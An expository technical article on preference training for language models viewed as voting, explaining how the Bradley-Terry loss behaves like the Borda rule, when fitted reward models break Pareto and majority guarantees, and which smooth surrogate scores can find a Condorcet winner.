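# Discrete and non-smooth voting objectives in AI alignment, and the differentiable surrogates used to train on them

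## Background: preference training as voting

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then train them further on human judgements. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and the training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often disagree about which response is better, but the developer ends up with a single model, so the training combines their judgements much as an election combines votes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has many results on how well different procedures do this.

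Voting theorists compare rules by the guarantees they offer, for instance that a candidate whom a majority prefers to every rival will win. Developers of language models instead use an algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that such losses function as voting rules, whether or not anyone chose them as such. The voting rules with the strongest majority guarantees are hard to use as losses because they rely on counts, such as the number of wins or disagreements. Counts change in jumps, while the standard training algorithm needs a quantity that changes gradually. Much of the research on this problem concerns surrogate losses, which are smooth substitutes for the counts, and how much of the original guarantee they preserve.

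### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. Next, they collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, where higher means preferred. The reward model is usually another language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Finally, they have the first model write responses, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate.

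RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training. Lambert lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Checkable answers don't need a vote, so the voting question arises where the training signal is somebody's preference.

In an early, well-documented use of the pipeline, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a modest amount of reading yields many comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair split in the same proportion,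 that figure would correspond to a majority of roughly 84 to 16 on each, though the real data presumably mix near-unanimous pairs with close ones. Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost, so it is hard to tell which pairs were close. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that where labellers disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group.

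Careless labelling does not explain all of this disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though they had a similar understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

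### The Bradley-Terry loss

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how rewards relate to choices. Write $r(a)$ for the reward of response $a$. The margin of $a$ over $b$ is the difference $r(a) - r(b)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

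The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any margin into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives about 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives about 0.12. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the margins.

Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of the Bradley-Terry loss

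$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the margin of the response that the person chose over the response that the person rejected. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, uses the slope of the loss to move every parameter of a model a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss must therefore have a slope at practically every point, and the slope must not be zero where the model can still improve. The Bradley-Terry loss satisfies both conditions. Its slope at margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is −0.12 at a margin of 2 and −0.88 at a margin of −2, so a comparison that the reward model gets wrong affects the parameter update more than one it gets right.

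When several people judge the same pair, their losses add up. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the total so that the votes are visible:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b} \, \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(b) - r(a)}\right),$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Take a single pair on which five people split 3 to 2. The loss is smallest at a margin of $\log(3/2)$, about 0.41, so the fitted rewards record the size of the majority as well as its direction. If the same five people had been unanimous, there would be no smallest value at all, because a larger margin would always lower the loss a little further. With three or more responses the margins are no longer independent (the margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C), and minimising the total means compromising between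 pairs. In the simplest setting, the ranking that results is the one given by the Borda rule, which orders candidates by their average support against the others.

There are two ways to understand this compromise. In the statistical view, every response has one true quality, people perceive it with some noise, and pooling their judgements brings the estimate closer to the truth. Ge and colleagues object that in alignment, people can legitimately disagree because they have different values or priorities. If the two people in the minority want something different from the model, and have not misjudged anything, more data will not settle their disagreement with the majority. It then becomes reasonable to judge the training loss by the standards we apply to voting rules.

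Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective of the reinforcement learning step: a high reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward function, the best model under this objective gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

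$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels out of the margin. The margin can then be computed from the probabilities of the two language models alone. DPO puts this margin directly into the Bradley-Terry loss. Each training step raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with more weight on the pairs that the model orders wrongly. Without these weights, the language model could degenerate.

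Rafailov and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning because a language model generates discrete words, so they cannot differentiate the objective directly. DPO removes this difficulty, but it does not remove the jumps in voting objectives, which come from counting votes.

### Profiles, majorities and axioms

In voting theory terms, the responses are candidates and the people who compare them are voters. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings or comparisons. For two candidates, the vote share of the first is the fraction of voters who prefer it to the second. Its net votes are the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the second.

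A Condorcet winner is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in head-to-head comparisons. Such a candidate may not exist. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates ABC from best to worst, another ranks them BCA, and a third ranks them CAB. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and no reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

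Voting theorists call the guarantees they ask of a rule axioms. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A reward model orders all the candidates, so Ge and colleagues work with two axioms about rankings:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the output ranks $a$ above $b$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that the model can express, the output is that ranking.

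Pareto optimality is a very weak demand, and every standard voting rule satisfies it in an ordinary election. Pairwise majority consistency extends the Condorcet idea from the winner to the whole order. It applies only to rankings the model can express, because reward models cannot produce every ranking. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. If three responses differ in only one feature, their length, a linear reward can rank the longest or the shortest first, but never the middle one, even if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

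### Three rules on one profile

The Borda rule ranks candidates by their average vote share against the others. Giving a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival produces the same order and is easier to do by hand. The Copeland rule ranks candidates by how many others they beat by majority. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter would order a pair of candidates the other way.

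These rules can disagree even in a tiny election. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two voters rank B, C, A.

| Pair | Votes | Vote share of the first | Net votes of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | +1 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | +1 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 1.0 | +5 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule picks B. A gets 6 points, all from the three voters who put it first. B gets 3 points from those voters and 4 from the other two, for a total of 7, and C gets 2. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 10 gives average vote shares of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

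The Copeland rule picks A, which beats two rivals, while B beats one and C none. The Kemeny rule compares all six possible rankings. The order A, B, C has 4 disagreements, because the two minority voters each disagree with it on A against B and on A against C. The order B, A, C has 5, and B, C, A has 6. The other three orders place C above B, which contradicts all five voters, and have 9, 10 and 11. The Kemeny rule therefore returns A, B, C, the order with the fewest disagreements. Pairwise majority consistency also requires this order, if the model can express it. All three rules put B above C, as Pareto optimality requires.

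The Borda rule is not obviously wrong to choose B, which is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five voters rank A last. A developer who wants a model that few people strongly dislike might well prefer B. But B wins only because C is also a candidate, even though every voter ranks C below B. Without C, the same voters would give A 3 points and B 2. An election includes C only if someone decides to run, whereas in preference training C is just another sampled response, so the developer's choice of which responses to compare can change how the others rank.

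### Where preference training is unlike an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, systematically describe how preference training differs from an election. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks all of them. In preference training, the candidates are all possible pairs of a prompt and a response, and their number is unlimited. Each person judges only a small fraction of them, only a few people judge any given response, and those people may not represent the wider population. An election must produce a winner, whereas a reward model must give sensible scores to responses that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into generalising from known preferences to new responses and aggregating the preferences of people who disagree. They observe that RLHF research has dealt almost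 exclusively with generalisation.

Some axioms do not carry over well. For example, the requirement that a candidate ranked first by a majority should win has no clear counterpart when there is no single winner to choose. For other axioms, Dai and Fleisig propose new versions that cover unseen responses and voters drawn from a population. Their Pareto condition roughly requires that if every voter's reward for $a$ exceeds that for $b$ by more than some threshold, the reward model's margin must exceed the threshold too. Their version of Condorcet consistency uses the average margin over the population. If three people prefer $a$ by 1 point each and two people prefer $b$ by 2 points each, the average favours $b$, although the majority favours $a$. This criterion may be defensible, but it measures strength of feeling, which comparisons reveal poorly, and it no longer protects majorities as Condorcet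 intended.

Ge and colleagues keep the classical definitions and assume complete rankings from every voter, which they concede would be infeasible to collect. This assumption does not weaken a negative result, since a loss that violates an axiom with complete information is unlikely to satisfy it with less. It matters more for positive results. A rule that depends on majorities can be run only if the majority directions are known, and data with one label per pair do not show them directly. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majority directions and the unanimous pairs by sampling, or fitting a small reward model to each person's comparisons and deriving a full ranking from it. Either way, the votes that enter the rule are partly the output of a model.

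## What the standard smooth losses aggregate, and which guarantees they break

The Bradley-Terry loss ranks candidates as the Borda rule does if each candidate can receive any reward, independently of the others, and voters compare every pair equally often. A real reward model does not meet the first condition, because it has to compute rewards from the text of the responses. But the idealised case shows how the loss itself aggregates conflicting preferences, separately from the model's limitations.

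### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

Write $w(a,b)$ for the vote share of $a$ against $b$. When $r(a)$ rises slightly, the total loss changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \big[\sigma(r(a) - r(b)) - w(a,b)\big].$$

Each bracket is the vote share that the rewards predict for $a$ against $b$, minus the share that $a$ actually received. At the minimum, no small change in any reward lowers the loss, so this sum is zero for every candidate. Each candidate's average predicted share therefore equals its average actual share, although the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

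The ranking follows from this balance. Let $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, summed over all candidates. This is the total vote share that the rewards predict for a candidate with reward $t$, and it increases with $t$. By the balance condition, $f(r(a))$ equals candidate $a$'s total actual vote share plus ½, where the ½ comes from comparing $a$ with itself. The rewards therefore rank candidates by average vote share, as the Borda rule does.

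*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this equivalence for RLHF, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that the loss has a minimum even when voters are unanimous. The fit averages over conflicting judgements in the same way whatever causes the conflict, such as people having different values, or one batch of comparisons rewarding helpfulness and another harmlessness. The short proof above follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which traces the balance condition back to Zermelo.

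### The five voters again

In the five-voter profile, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. With A's reward set to 0, the balance conditions give B a reward of about 0.31 and C a reward of about −1.24.

| Pair | Actual vote share of the first | Fitted margin | Predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| A against C | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.82 |

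B ends above A, although 60% of the voters prefer A. All three pairwise predictions are well off, but their averages match the Borda averages of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If gradient descent starts with all rewards at zero, the initial prediction is an even split on every pair. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than predicted against each rival, so its reward rises in proportion to 0.2. B's win rate is 0.1 lower than predicted against A but 0.5 higher against C, so its reward rises in proportion to 0.4. B's unanimous win over C therefore outweighs its narrow loss to A from the first step.

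If the votes had followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the fit would have reproduced every vote share, and the majority order would have matched the Borda order. The two orders differ here because no three rewards can produce the shares 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 together. This kind of misfit is common when people disagree about values, since their disagreements need not follow the logistic form.

This profile shows that the Bradley-Terry fit breaks pairwise majority consistency, even with free rewards, complete rankings and equally frequent comparisons. The pairwise majorities give the ranking A, B, C, but the fit returns B, A, C, so it also fails to put the Condorcet winner, A, first. A developer may want the broadly acceptable B anyway, but Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the Borda rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

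The next stage of training can magnify the small margin of 0.31. Under the formula that DPO also relies on, the best model multiplies the starting model's odds of B against A by $e^{0.31/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of B, the response that most voters rejected, increase by a factor of about 21.

The result depends on which responses are sampled and how often. Halpern and colleagues show that when some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the fit ranks each response by its expected vote share against a randomly drawn rival. In the five-voter profile, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and A comes first if C makes up less. When the three responses are equally frequent, C's share is a third, so B comes first. If the model instead writes A in four wordings that voters like equally, and B and C in one wording each, C's share drops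 to a sixth and A comes first, although no voter's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially natural for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer.

Voters can exploit the same dependence. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a Borda-like rule combines them. If the three majority voters in the example falsely ranked C above B, A would win with 6 Borda points, against 5 for C and 4 for B.

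Pareto optimality does hold in this setting. If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, then anyone who ranks $b$ above some third candidate also ranks $a$ above it. So $a$'s vote share against each third candidate is at least as large as $b$'s, and $a$ wins every vote against $b$. This gives $a$ a higher Borda average and a higher fitted reward than $b$. Ge and colleagues credit Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) with an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry with free rewards satisfies Pareto optimality.

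### Linear rewards can overrule a unanimous vote

This guarantee disappears once the rewards must come from features. The main theorem of Ge and colleagues concerns linear rewards and a broad family of losses. Let $\ell(m)$ be the loss when the response that a voter prefers leads by a margin of $m$. The theorem requires that:

- $\ell$ is convex, so its graph never bends downwards;
- some margin gives a lower loss than a margin of 0 does;
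- $\ell$ either never increases as the margin grows, or is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

Under these conditions, any rule that returns the ranking of the linear reward with the lowest total loss fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The Bradley-Terry loss, the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$ and the squared loss $(1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the margin, all meet the conditions. The theorem does not cover non-convex losses.

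A rule fails an axiom if it violates it on even one profile. Ge and colleagues construct such a profile from three candidates and a near copy of each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version with concrete numbers and uses it for a simulation. Each candidate has two features. A 60% majority gives both features a weight of 1, and the other 40% give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second. The last column shows the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss with complete rankings and no noise.

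| Candidate | Features | Reward for the majority | Reward for the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| $a'$ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| $b'$ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.281 |
| $c'$ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted ranking puts $c$ above $c'$, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because it swaps the last two candidates in the majority's ranking, even though that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can express it.

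The two groups disagree about every pair except this one. The fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.26 and the second only 0.02 to settle the large disagreements between the $a$, $b$ and $c$ groups. With these weights, a small loss in the first feature counts for more than a gain twice as large in the second. A larger weight on the second feature would correct the order of $c$ and $c'$, but would also change the rewards of $a$ and $b$, on which the other comparisons depend. With free rewards, the fit could raise the reward of $c'$ alone.

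The error hardly matters within this profile, but it could be serious when the reward model generalises to responses that nobody has compared. Here $c'$ scores only 0.002 below $c$, which with $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds between them by about 2%. A new response with features (−1, 2) differs from $c$ in the same direction as $c'$ does, but a hundred times as far. Both groups would clearly prefer it to $c$, yet the fitted linear reward scores it 0.21 lower.

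In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report a mistake in the published proof and note that the theorem still holds with a correct choice of weights. In the original proof, the copy $c'$ has features $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small distance and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the majority's weights are (1, 1). These weights give $c'$ a reward of $(\delta - 1)\varepsilon$, which is negative, so the majority would rank $c'$ below $c$ and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. The weights $(1, 2/\delta)$ fix this, because they give $c'$ a reward of $\varepsilon$ and leave the rest of the majority's ranking as the proof needs it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also fixes the proof, but does so by keeping the weights (1, 1) and setting $\delta$ to 2, as in the table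 above.

Some rules satisfy both axioms with linear rewards. One is Ge and colleagues' version of the leximax Copeland rule, which is restricted to rankings that respect every unanimous preference. But this rule does not work by minimising a loss of this kind.

### A limited budget for the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found the result counterintuitive and looked for a smaller example to explain it. Their example has a single voter, so disagreement plays no part. Instead, they fix the length of the weight vector at 1. The voter gives the two features weights of, say, 0.5 and 1. The three candidates are $a$ at (1, 0), $b$ at (0, 0) and $c$ at (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$.

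The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.45, 0.89), and they order all three pairs correctly. But the Bradley-Terry loss is lower at about (0.998, 0.055).

| Comparison | Margin with the voter's weights | Loss | Margin with the fitted weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| $c$ over $b$ | 0.04 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
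| Total | | 1.68 | | 1.34 |

The fit ranks $b$ and $c$ in the wrong order, which raises the loss on that pair by 0.07 but lowers the loss on the other two pairs by about 0.4. The increase is small because $b$ and $c$ are so close together that no weight vector of length 1 could separate them by much. Without the limit on length, the conflict between the pairs would disappear, because the voter's weights could grow indefinitely, every margin would grow with them, and the total loss would approach zero.

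Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length of the weight vector to a budget. Comparisons can change the loss more if their directions are common in the data or their two responses are far apart in feature space, so they have more influence over how the fit uses that budget.

With several voters, disagreement can limit the length of the weight vector without an imposed bound. When two voters disagree about a pair, the loss contains both $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+e^{m})$, so a large margin in either direction makes the loss large. If the difference vectors of the disputed pairs point in enough directions, this keeps the whole weight vector short. In the six-candidate profile, voters disagree on fourteen of the fifteen pairs, and the difference vector of the one unanimous pair is very short. Hollender and Kraiczy also study balanced comparison data as a remedy.

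This explanation suggests that trouble arises when there are too many candidates for the reward model to fit freely. A linear function of two features can assign any rewards to three candidates that do not lie on one line, so the Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimous votes among them whenever a minimum exists. Nasipuri and colleagues show more generally that a linear reward can express every ranking if the candidates outnumber the features by at most one and their positions are not specially aligned. Preference datasets contain far more responses than that, so in practice the reward model has to compromise.

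### Do more flexible models solve the problem?

Linear rewards on fixed features are a crude stand-in for a language model. A flexible enough reward model restores Pareto optimality on a fixed, finite set of candidates, because each candidate's reward can vary independently and the Borda argument then applies. But this flexibility doesn't help with pairwise majority consistency, because as the rewards become less constrained, the fitted ranking approaches the Borda order, which can contradict the majority, as it does in the five-voter profile.

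Hollender and Kraiczy prove two negative results for models of any fixed size. The first covers polynomials, which can multiply features together and raise them to powers. For every degree, there is a profile with only two features and three voters on which the best polynomial reward of at most that degree fails both axioms. The result requires a loss that, like the Bradley-Terry loss, is strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and still decreasing at a margin of 0.

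The simplest case of their construction is degree 1. Two voters care only about the first feature, $x$, and one voter cares only about the second, $y$. Candidates $p$ and $p'$ both start at (0, 0), while $q$ is at about (1.52, −2.04) and $s$ at about (1.88, −2.75). The majority prefers $s$ to $q$ and $q$ to $p$, and the third voter prefers the reverse. The rewards that minimise the loss are 0 for $p$ and $p'$, 0.52 for $q$ and 0.88 for $s$, which the function $-x-y$ produces. This function falls when either feature rises, the opposite of what any voter wants, but it fits the data because each move from $p$ to $q$ to $s$ lowers $y$ by more than it raises $x$. If $p'$ then moves a tiny step so that it has slightly more of both features, all three voters prefer it to $p$, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

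Higher-degree polynomials are more flexible, so Hollender and Kraiczy add more candidates. They use $d(d+1)+2$ candidates for degree $d$ (112 for degree 10), arranged so that $-x-y$ is the only polynomial of that degree that produces the best rewards. A small change in $p'$ shifts the minimum only slightly, so the best polynomial stays close to $-x-y$ and leads to the same mistake.

Their second result concerns small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, then increases linearly. For every fixed width of at least two units, there is a finite limit on parameter size such that the best network within that limit can still violate Pareto optimality. The construction is similar but needs more candidates, and their number grows with the cube of the width. The theorem does not cover pairwise majority consistency.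 Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Hollender and Kraiczy first fix the size of the model and then place the candidates where that model will fail. A larger model could handle the same candidates, and making it fail would require a new arrangement. There is no obvious reason for real responses to fall in such positions. Unlike the models in the theorems, large reward models usually learn their own features during training, and developers often stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. The proofs therefore show that no fixed size of these models guarantees Pareto optimality, but how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference is an empirical question.

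Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence on this for linear rewards, using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to write statements meant to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four of these statements. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 elections, converted the statements into 768 features with an existing language model, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. This reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five voters agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs on which a majority, but not all, agreed. Other linear rewards on the same features reversed far fewer of both, so the errors are due at least partly to the loss and not just to the features.

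The gap between the two figures fits the theory. Even with unrestricted rewards, the Borda order would override some majorities, while every reversed unanimous pair comes from the restriction to linear rewards or from incomplete training. The low rate for unanimous pairs may matter less with dozens of human raters, who rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training methods in which the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. There, a reversed unanimous pair means that the reward model gives the lower score to a response that is better on every principle.

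## Why majority-based rules produce jumps, flat stretches and kinks

Methods with stronger guarantees than the Bradley-Terry loss often rely on discrete or non-smooth objectives, as An, Nakshbandi and Du observe in *Differential Voting* (2026). The terms "discrete" and "non-smooth" cover several problems, some of which stop gradient descent altogether while others hardly matter in practice.

### Jumps, flat stretches and kinks

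A jump is a sudden change in the value of a function. The Copeland rule gives candidate $a$ the score

$$C(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} \mathbf{1}\big[w(a,b) > \tfrac12\big],$$

where $w(a,b)$ is the vote share of $a$ against $b$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If $a$'s vote share against $b$ rises from 0.1 to 0.49, its score stays the same. The score goes up by 1 when the share passes one half, and further support from there to unanimity adds nothing.

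On a flat stretch, a function does not change at all over a range of inputs. An example is the Kemeny count of disagreements, which An and colleagues write as a function of the rewards:

$$K(r) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b} \, \mathbf{1}\big[r(b) > r(a)\big].$$

With A's reward fixed at 1 and C's at 0 in the five-voter profile, the count depends only on B's reward. It is 9 when B is below C, 4 when B is between C and A, and 5 when B is above A. If training starts with B at 2, lowering it slightly leaves the count at 5. The slope is therefore zero and gradient descent doesn't move B, although any value between 0 and 1 would be better.

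The Kemeny count and the Copeland score are both step functions, but of different variables. The Kemeny count is a step function of the rewards, which training adjusts, and it jumps only where two rewards cross. For a fixed ranking, it is proportional to the vote shares that go against that ranking, so it varies smoothly with the votes. The Copeland score is a step function of the votes.

At a kink, the value is continuous but the slope changes suddenly. Kinks appear in objectives that protect the worst-off group, such as

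$$G(\pi) = \min_{u} F_u(\pi),$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ gets from the model $\pi$. The slope changes when a different group becomes the worst off. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for individuals instead of groups, and traces it to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

### Every rule that picks one winner must jump

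Suppose that vote shares can vary continuously, as they nearly do when there are many voters. Take two profiles for which a rule picks different winners, and replace the voters of the first with those of the second, a few at a time. The vote shares change gradually, but the winner must change abruptly at some point because there are only finitely many candidates. In topological terms, a continuous function from a connected set to a finite set is constant.

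This argument applies to both the Borda rule and the Copeland rule. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the voters rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A. A's Borda average is $x$ and B's is $1 - x/2$, so the Borda winner switches from B to A when $x$ passes two thirds. The Copeland winner switches the same way when $x$ passes one half.

Abrupt changes of winner are therefore not unique to majority rules. But preference training uses the scores behind the winner, and these change very differently under the two rules. When A overtakes B under the Borda rule, their averages are almost equal before and after, so a model trained on these scores would treat the two responses almost alike throughout. Under the Copeland rule, A's score jumps from 0 to 2 while B's drops from 2 to 1, so a few votes would sharply change the behaviour of a model trained on those scores.

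Ge and colleagues focus particularly on C1 rules, which use only the direction of each pairwise majority and ignore its size. A finite set of candidates has finitely many patterns of majority directions, so a score based only on those directions can take only finitely many values. The score therefore either stays constant or jumps. The Copeland rule is a C1 rule, but the Kemeny rule is not, because it counts how many voters disagree with a ranking's order of each pair.

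### A differentiable score that finds the Condorcet winner

The Condorcet guarantee by itself does not require jumps in the scores. The score below and its proof are an original derivation, not a published result, though the score closely resembles one from the 1980s. Write $N(b,a)$ for the net votes of $b$ against $a$, and score each candidate by

$$S(a) = -\sum_{b \neq a} \max\big(0,\, N(b,a)\big)^2 .$$

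In words, add up the squared net votes in the contests that $a$ loses, and put a minus sign in front. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest score:

1. No square is negative, so $S(a)$ is at most 0, and it equals 0 exactly when $a$ loses no contest.
2. A Condorcet winner loses no contest, so it scores 0.
3. Every other candidate loses at least to the Condorcet winner, so it scores less than 0.

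The score is also differentiable in the vote shares. With $n$ voters, $N(b,a) = n(1 - 2w(a,b))$, and the slope of $S(a)$ with respect to $w(a,b)$ is $4n \max(0, N(b,a))$. This slope shrinks to zero as $a$ approaches a tie with $b$ and stays at zero once $a$ is ahead.

The table compares the scores of A and B in the two-ranking example. The last column shows net votes divided by the number of voters, so it does not depend on the size of the electorate.

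| Share ranking A, B, C | Borda averages of A and B | Copeland scores of A and B | Squared-loss scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.775 | 0 and 2 | −0.02 and 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.725 | 2 and 1 | 0 and −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 2 and 1 | 0 and −0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.65 | 2 and 1 | 0 and −0.16 |

The squared-loss score picks the same winner as the Copeland rule in every row, but its values change gradually, so a narrow winner has only a tiny lead. At a share of 0.51, A leads B by 0.0004, and a model trained on these scores would barely favour A. Any continuous score has this problem in some form, because two candidates must have equal scores at the point where they change places.

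Without the squares, this is nearly a rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, which adds up the margins of a candidate's losses and elects the candidate with the lowest total. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (McCabe-Dansted, 2010) describes Tideman's rule as an approximation to the Dodgson rule, which picks the candidate that would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to stop losing any contest. The three-line proof also works for Tideman's rule, but its score has a kink wherever a contest is tied. Squaring removes the kink and gives heavy defeats more weight. Under Tideman's rule, a candidate that loses one contest by 3 votes has a total of 3 and ranks ahead of a candidate that loses four contests by 1 vote each, whose total is 4. With squares, the totals are 9 and 4, so the order reverses. Such differences can affect the result only when there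 is no Condorcet winner.

McCabe-Dansted also discusses Dodgson Quick, a variant that halves each losing margin and rounds the result up to a whole number. This rounding puts jumps back into the score. The Condorcet guarantee does not require it, but it is meant to match the original Dodgson rule more closely. When votes are independent and every ranking is equally likely, Dodgson Quick converges to the Dodgson rule exponentially fast as the electorate grows, and Tideman's rule does not.

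The Condorcet guarantee requires a score that is a non-linear function of the vote shares. Suppose instead that the score is linear in them and treats all candidates alike. The score of $a$ must then give equal weight to each of $a$'s shares against its rivals. Contests between two rivals add only a constant, because the shares of $b$ against $c$ and of $c$ against $b$ sum to 1. Apart from that constant, the score is a 
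multiple of the Borda average, so it produces the Borda order, its reverse or a tie among all candidates. The five-voter profile rules out the Borda order. A non-linear function avoids this problem but is harder to estimate when each pair has only one or two labels.

The squared-loss score has a weaker guarantee than the Copeland and Kemeny rules because it can violate pairwise majority consistency. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so a consistent rule would output A, B, C. But B loses to A by 5 votes and scores −25, while C loses two contests by 1 vote each and scores −2, so the score ranks them A, C, B. Removing the winner and rescoring the remaining candidates would restore the majority order, but each removal is a discrete step. This example does not rule out a different score that is smooth and satisfies pairwise majority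 consistency.

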